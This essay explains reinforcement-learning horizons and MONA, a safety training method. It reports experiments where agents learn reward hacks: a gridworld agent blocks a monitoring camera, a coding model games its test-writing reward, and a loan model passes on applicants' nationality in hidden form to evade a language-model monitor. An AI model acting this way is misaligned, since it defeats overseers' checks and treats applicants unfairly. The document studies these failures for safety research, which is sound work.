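Samiei, Precup and Masset (2026), in *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, studied how the best discount depends on where the rewards are. Their agents collected 40 rewards scattered around two points in a grid. A nominal horizon of 16 steps worked best when the rewards lay close to those points, and 32 steps worked best when they were more spread out. Longer horizons also helped when there were fewer rewards.

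These measurements came after about 9,900 episodes, so the benefit of a moderate horizon was not just faster early learning. But the agent's table of values recorded only its position and direction, not which rewards it had already collected. The long-run value of a given square therefore mixed visits when many rewards remained with visits when few did. This may partly explain why shorter horizons worked better, since hidden information can also favour them in theory.

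The researchers then built a system that adjusts its horizon to the state. It learns ten critics with different discounts and mixes their values, giving more weight to short-range critics in some states and long-range critics in others. It learns the weights by comparing the mixed value with an undiscounted target, the next reward plus the mixed value of the next state, so it still aims to predict total reward.

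One experiment tested the method on three grid tasks in sequence, with 4,000 episodes of each. In the first task, the agent had to collect scattered rewards. In the second, it had to reach a goal while avoiding lava. In the third, it had to collect a large prize before the prize disappeared, then pick up some small rewards. Each task offered up to 40 points. Over ten runs, the returns ranged from 36 to 40, about as good as the best single discount for each task, and nobody had to find that discount in advance.

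The agent did less well in the last task than the totals suggest. It learned to collect the prize, worth 36 points, in every run, but collected the other four points inconsistently. In five runs, the system gave most weight to discounts that did worse on their own. The learning rates were also tuned separately for each task, so the system did not adapt entirely by itself.

### Fewer links in the chain

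In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary temporal-difference learning scales badly to long tasks because each prediction inherits errors from the next. They propose "horizon reduction", which here means shortening the chain of predictions between the present and the goal, not ignoring later rewards.

The researchers demonstrated the problem with a simulated combination lock, a line of 256 to 4,096 states. In each state, the correct action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches the end. They compared DQN with one-step targets against a version that adds up 64 rewards before it bootstraps.

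The one-step version got worse faster as the lock grew longer. Both versions matched their own targets about equally well, but the one-step version's values were much further from the correct ones, and the errors increased with distance from the end. Larger networks and slower learning helped little or not at all. Errors can build up between the horizons of FHTD in the same way.

A 64-step fixed-horizon critic would not solve a long lock, because it would assign −64 to every action through most of the lock, the same kind of tie as in the maze. Park and colleagues avoid such ties by using ordinary n-step targets, which end with an estimate of long-run value.

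The researchers also trained agents on up to a billion recorded steps from each of four difficult robotics tasks, about 1,000 times the usual amount of data. The tasks were moving eight cubes, solving two light puzzles with a robot arm, and walking a humanoid robot through a large maze. None of the four standard methods solved all the tasks, and none made any progress with the cubes. Enlarging one method's network to 591 million parameters was not enough either.

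Adding up more rewards before bootstrapping improved results on many of the tasks, with a network of the same size. Park and colleagues also introduced SHARSA, which first picks a state to aim for several steps ahead and then picks the actions to get there. Only a variant called double SHARSA achieved more than trivial success on all four tasks, and no method mastered all of them. They note that their approach reduces how much errors build up but doesn't remove the cause.

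The Atari, grid-world and robotics results all come from agents that choose actions to increase long-run reward. They are good evidence that short-range predictions can help such agents learn better, but not that an agent does well when it ignores rewards after a cut-off, so they don't show what a myopic planner would lose.

### The missing experiment

Researchers would need to put a fixed-horizon critic at the leaves of a search and vary both the search depth d and the critic's horizon h to measure that loss. No published study appears to have done this. De Asis and colleagues varied the horizon without any search, and planning experiments usually vary the search depth while using a long-run critic.

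Some of the closest comparisons set leaf values to zero, which corresponds to h = 0. Hamze and colleagues did this in the truck simulation. *Model-based Lookahead Reinforcement Learning* (2019) did it with search depths of 2, 5 and 20, and found that a learned long-run value did better than zero at the same depth. With the learned value, searching five steps ahead did about as well as searching 20. The paper suggests this was because errors in its model built up over longer simulations.

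A deeper search can also make up for a poor critic. *Infinite-Horizon Value Function Approximation for Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports that, with either of two learned value functions at the leaves, a robot-arm controller came closer to ideal performance as its search got deeper. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) finds that how search depth affects reward depends on the environment. Neither result shows what happens when the critic's own horizon changes.

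The researchers could start with the slippery maze, because its rules are simple enough to give the planner an exact model. With a window of 16 steps, they could pair searches of 1, 4, 8 and 16 steps with critics covering the remaining 15, 12, 8 and 0 steps. Exact critics would lead to equally good choices for all four pairs, so any differences would come from errors in the learned values. In a second test, they could keep the search at four steps and lengthen the critic's horizon from 0 to 60, with a long-run critic for comparison. Measuring the agents both early and late in training would show whether a short window only speeds up learning or also limits the final policy.

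## Can foresight be added back without losing the short horizon?

Most ways of restoring foresight also give up the short horizon. A longer window, a separate tail value or a suitably shaped reward makes the planner pursue distant rewards again. An overseer can instead supply the foresight by judging each step. The planner then still has no incentive to pursue rewards after its window, but its foresight depends on how well the overseer can foresee consequences.

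### A longer window

The simplest remedy is to count rewards over more steps, either by searching deeper or by lengthening the critic's horizon. At a discount of 0.99, every 69 extra steps halve the largest possible loss from ignoring rewards beyond the horizon. Lengthening the critic's horizon takes less computation than searching deeper, which adds many more leaves to score, but it lets errors build up through a longer chain of estimates.

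In either case the planner now plans for the extra steps, including any harmful opportunities in them. In the earlier tampering example, extending the horizon from three steps to four changed the planner's preference from honest work to tampering. So adding a step to capture a delayed benefit may also make a delayed hack worthwhile.

The planner uses its model and critic to evaluate later steps. An engineer can read the simulated steps of a search and can subtract the critic's values at neighbouring horizons to find out when it predicts reward, but can't tell from those values why it predicts reward then.

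### A separate tail value

A program can also keep its short-range prediction and learn a second one for everything afterwards. Kalweit, Huegle and Boedecker (2019), in *Composite Q-learning*, call the first part a *truncated Q-function* and the second a *shifted Q-function*. Both assume that the agent will always take the action with the highest long-run value Q. If a* is that action in the next state, the targets for link i of each chain are

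$$\text{truncated: } R_{t+1} + \gamma\, Q^{\text{tr}}_{i-1}(S_{t+1}, a^*) \qquad \text{shifted: } \gamma\, Q^{\text{sh}}_{i-1}(S_{t+1}, a^*)$$

The truncated chain starts from zero, as FHTD does. The shifted chain starts from Q and leaves out the reward at every link, so after n links it estimates the discounted long-run value of the state n steps ahead. The two parts add up to the full return, and the program uses their sum at the next state to update Q.

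With the earlier rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 10 and γ = 1, the three-step truncated value is 1 and the shifted value is 10. An agent that acts on their sum, 11, waits for the 10 instead of taking the immediate 2, just as it would with any accurate long-run critic.

The split also restores the feedback loop that FHTD removed. The shifted chain starts from Q, and the end of the chain forms part of the target for Q. Kalweit and colleagues acknowledge that this loop can cause instability and add a term to the training objective to counter it. Schmitt and colleagues avoid the loop by starting their chain from the long-run value of the behaviour policy.

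The split can make learning faster. The shifted targets contain no rewards, so noisy rewards don't affect them directly and the program can learn them at a higher rate. If every part has the same learning rate, the method is equivalent to ordinary Q-learning. In example runs on a simple chain of states, learning the shifted part at ten times the rate of the rest gave a speed-up over Q-learning of 11% with 10 states and 66% with 100.

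Kalweit and colleagues then added the method to TD3, a standard algorithm for robot control, and tested it on three simulated robots. To make learning harder, they replaced the reward with random noise 40% of the time. The table gives the highest return reached, averaged over eight runs.

| Robot | TD3 | Composite TD3 |
|---|---|---|
| Walker | 3,063 | 4,041 |
| Hopper | 2,386 | 2,931 |
| Humanoid | 4,453 | 5,019 |

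The composite critic had four layers and the TD3 critic had two, so the split may not explain the whole difference, although the researchers tuned each network's size separately.

The two parts are hard to interpret. In the noisy humanoid test, the truncated predictions remained inaccurate even though the robot learned to move well. The policy also maximises a separate output for Q, which is trained on the sum of the two parts but may not equal it. The parts show roughly how much of a value comes from the far future, but not which events would produce it. Deleting the shifted part wouldn't make a planner myopic, because the truncated part predicts the rewards of a policy chosen for its long-run return.

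### Foresight in the reward

*Potential-based shaping* assigns each state a number Φ, its potential, and rewards the agent for moving to states with higher potential. It does this by adding $\gamma\Phi(S_{t+1}) - \Phi(S_t)$ to each step's reward.

Over two steps, the discounted extra terms are $\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)$ and $\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)$. The potential of the middle state cancels. Over h steps, the same thing happens to every state in between:

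$$\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\right] = \gamma^h\Phi(s_h) - \Phi(s_0)$$

Every plan starts from the current state, so $\Phi(s_0)$ doesn't affect the choice between plans. The remaining term, $\gamma^h\Phi(s_h)$, is a bonus that depends on the state where the planning window ends. With discounting and bounded potentials, this bonus shrinks to zero as the window grows without limit, so the best long-run policy stays the same. The bonus remains when the window is fixed, and it can change which plan the planner chooses.

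If the potential is the best long-run value, $v_*$, then a planner with window L maximises its L rewards plus $\gamma^L v_*(s_L)$, apart from the constant at the start. This sum is the full long-run return, so the planner accounts for the whole far future even when L is 1.

Rougher potentials can also help. In the undiscounted investment example, the seven-step planner did not invest because investing scored 0.2 lower than not investing, so any potential above 0.2 for having invested would make it invest. In the slippery maze, an eight-step critic assigned −8 to every action over much of the grid. A potential equal to minus the number of moves to the goal would break those ties, because ending the window nearer the goal would score higher.

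The search and the critic must both use the shaped rewards. If only the critic does, its value at each leaf has that leaf's potential subtracted from it. The subtracted amount differs between plans and makes the planner avoid promising leaves.

Shaping the critic is equivalent to starting the recursion over horizons from Φ instead of zero. If $W^h = V^h + \Phi$, where $V^h$ is the shaped value, then $W^0 = \Phi$ and each later $W^h$ is the ordinary reward plus the discounted $W^{h-1}$ at the next state. With a fixed potential, each horizon still bootstraps only from the next shorter one, so the critic keeps the stability of FHTD but gives up the short-range objective.

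Whether an engineer can inspect the added foresight depends on where the potential came from. An engineer can read and argue about a rule such as "minus the number of moves to the goal", but a learned long-run value is as opaque when used as a potential as it is in a critic.

Some people interested in AI safety have proposed using this equivalence deliberately, by giving a short-sighted system a reward that approximates the long-run value a well-intentioned, far-sighted agent would calculate. With a perfect approximation, the system would behave exactly like the far-sighted agent, so the short horizon would add no safety. The proposal helps only if the approximation comes from a more trustworthy source than long-range optimisation, which can turn a small mistake in the reward into a large error in the value. The source usually suggested is human judgement of individual actions.

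### An overseer who judges each step

The MONA method described earlier (the name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval) is based on this idea. In each state, the agent learns to choose

$$a = \arg\max_a \left[r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)\right]$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The approval serves as the potential at the end of a one-step window, but the overseer must judge the action without seeing its outcome. Farquhar and colleagues prove that if the approval equals the best long-run value of the next state, the agent acts optimally for the long run, as the shaping result implies. If the approval equals the value of letting an expert take over after the action, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

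They also describe a longer-horizon version, which adds up the immediate rewards over several steps and then takes the overseer's approval at the end. A planner could do the same by searching a fixed window and using the overseer's judgement as its leaf value.

The coding experiment shows how MONA differs from ordinary training. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests and then a program to pass them. A fixed copy of the model rated ten tests for validity and correctness, and the program's reward was the share of those tests it passed. The two training methods differed only in how they used these rewards. Ordinary training used both to update the test-writing, while MONA used only the rating to update the test-writing and only the program's reward to update the program-writing.

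The test-writing reward had a tenth of the weight of the programming reward, so under ordinary training a 5-point rise in the percentage of tests passed outweighed a 0.4-point drop in the rating. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training achieved a higher measured reward, but MONA's programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it using only the rewritten text. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the correct answer and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so relying on cash flow would earn 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. A second language model monitored the rewritten text and penalised any reference to nationality.

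The ordinarily trained model scored well above 0.4 and was almost never penalised. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the model's performance fell sharply. It was evidently passing on the nationality in a hidden form, and in one example it described the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made almost no difference. The researchers later found that the hidden signals can appear even without pressure from the monitor, and speculated that the model's regular safety training was responsible.

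Camera Dropbox, a simulation on a small grid, tested different horizons. The agent was supposed to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera's view with one box and then push both into the hole. The agent received a reward of 1 for each box and -0.01 for every other step. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps, so an agent that counted rewards over the whole episode always gained by going back for the second box.

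The researchers computed the agent's choices exactly, which made it a fixed-horizon planner with a perfect model and no learned critic. The approval was the value function of a policy that already did the task as intended. With a one-step horizon, the agent pushed in a single box, but as the horizon grew, it increasingly blocked the camera.

When the researchers added noise to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task reliably, but at some horizons it still performed well without using the hack. When blocking the camera took more boxes, longer horizons remained safe. The safe horizon therefore depends on the hack, and the experiment does not show what it would be for other tasks.

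MONA's short horizon also removed the hack after an agent had learned it, rather than only preventing its discovery. When a neural network started with a policy that always blocked the camera, training with MONA replaced that policy with the intended behaviour.

The approval in these experiments came from language models in two cases and from a known good policy in the grid world, but never from people. The experiments support the claim that a short horizon can prevent multi-step hacks when the approval is reasonable. They provide much less evidence about whether people can supply such approval for difficult work.

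### When approval fails

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit within one step. In the coding experiment, a model could write a program that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. A designer can also shorten the steps, so that an overseer has less to check in each one.

The method can also leave an agent indifferent to a multi-step hack. If a rater scored only correctness, trivial tests would get full marks and the agent would have no reason to avoid them. Daniel Filan raised this objection in an AXRP podcast interview with David Lindner, one of MONA's developers. Lindner replied that the language model rating the tests probably also gave higher scores to thorough ones, as a person would. The researchers did not test a rater that scored correctness alone, so some of the success may come from the higher scores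 for thoroughness and from the agent's initial behavior.

A more serious failure occurs when the approval depends on real outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers scored each rewritten application by having a frozen copy of the model decide on it and checking the result. The agent being trained then learned to convey nationality through the tone of its text. It still optimised only one step, but the reward for that step now depended partly on whether the hack later succeeded.

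Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of approval methods, from human judgement to ordinary reinforcement learning. In one of the safest, overseers predict how useful an action would be if they had to finish the task themselves. At the other extreme, overseers let the agent finish the task and base their approval on the reward it earned, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

In between, an overseer might consult a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. Traders could notice the hidden signals in a loan application and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would see the prediction but not the reason for it, and would approve the hack.

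More generally, Filan argues that overseers are safe if they don't realise that a strange plan will work, because they then have no reason to approve it. They are also safe if they understand how it will work and object. The danger arises when they foresee that it will work but not how, for example if they foresee the profit from a new company structure but not the fraud that produces it. Lindner expects this to be uncommon when people rely on their own judgement, but accepts that prediction markets could cause it.

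*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces the grid-world experiment and adds learned approval. It treats the choice of approval method as an open problem and warns that the protection may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes. Few other researchers appear to have tested MONA. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped for more realistic demonstrations, but that the language models available when they began explored too poorly for the training to work.

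Even good approval does not guarantee a harmless agent. MONA removes a reason to prepare hacks, but a model may have acquired long-term aims elsewhere, and short-range training does not necessarily produce short-range reasoning.

### How much performance does it give up?

MONA leaves judgement about the far future to the overseer, who can explain, record and change it. Supporters consider this the main benefit, because the agent learns only long-range strategies that make sense to the overseer. Critics think this restriction makes the agent less competitive, since an agent trained directly on results could also learn good strategies that nobody understands.

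The standard example is move 37 in the second game of the 2016 match between AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. AlphaGo's move looked like a mistake to experts but turned out to be excellent. Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn.

Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this example overstates the downside. Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it, so a panel of strong players might have approved it. Filan finds some of the program's new opening moves harder to appreciate, but says people can often see their value by looking about ten moves ahead, in a game of around 200. If he is right, a ten-step search with human judgement at the leaves could find many moves that one-step approval would miss.

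He also proposed training a Go program with a good amateur's judgement as its approval signal, then measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. Lindner welcomed the idea, but nobody appears to have published such a test, so the size of the performance loss is mostly guesswork.

Lindner argues that MONA could greatly exceed human ability, because people can often recognise a good idea that they wouldn't have had. As a research supervisor, he sometimes reads a proposal he would never have thought of and immediately wants someone to carry it out. He does not claim that MONA would match the best results of ordinary training.

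Approval also takes time and money. Lindner expects it to cost more than MONA saves in computation, though approval may help an agent find good first steps sooner. He recommends making each step as long as possible without letting the agent cause catastrophic or irreversible harm. For a research agent, that might mean reviewing its approach after an hour instead of its results after a day. The safe length would shrink as agents became more capable, because a sufficiently powerful one could do great damage within an hour.

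A planner would need far more judgements from the overseer than an agent that asks only about the actions it takes. With four actions and a three-step search, it compares 64 leaves for every decision, or 32,000 over a 500-step task, so in practice a learned model would have to imitate the overseer. The search would then favour the leaves the model overrated most. Among 64 equally good leaves with independent, normally distributed errors, the highest score would be too high by about 2.3 standard deviations. People could still check a sample of the model's judgements against their own, but most of the foresight would again come from a learned critic.

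### Do some tasks need long-run goals?

Some people argue that the most important tasks require an AI that directly pursues long-run results. In one version, making the world safe requires a single large act that stops anyone from building a dangerous AI. The act would take so long and be so far beyond human ability that only a powerful system aiming at distant consequences could carry it out.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in his report *Scheming AIs*, gives this argument some weight but thinks it doesn't account for the difference between producing a plan and checking one. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars by the end of next year, legally and ethically, and have no idea how. You ask an AI for a plan and then for the next step as events unfold. The AI cares only about the reward you give for each suggestion. If you can recognise good suggestions, its best strategy is to offer steps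 that lead to the billion dollars. The AI would be applying superhuman planning to a distant goal, but only to the extent that you encouraged this with short-term rewards.

The example assumes that people can tell good steps from bad ones and that the AI can't seize control of the reward. It shows that long-range results don't logically require an AI with long-range goals, but not that people could supervise every important task this way. Carlsmith acknowledges that some tasks may be too hard even to check, that developers may not be able to control which goals their systems acquire, and that someone could fairly easily turn a powerful short-term system into a dangerous long-term one.

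His case is stronger for work that people can divide into short, checkable pieces. He thinks AI systems without long-term goals could do much of the research needed for AI safety, for instance by finding bugs in code, running short experiments and writing papers for people to review. The people supervising them would have to consider the longer-term effects.

Even so, Carlsmith expects strong pressure to train AI systems on long-run results, because a company trying to maximise its profit over the next year will want a system that optimises for that. If systems trained this way perform better, developers may choose them even where short-range ones would be good enough.
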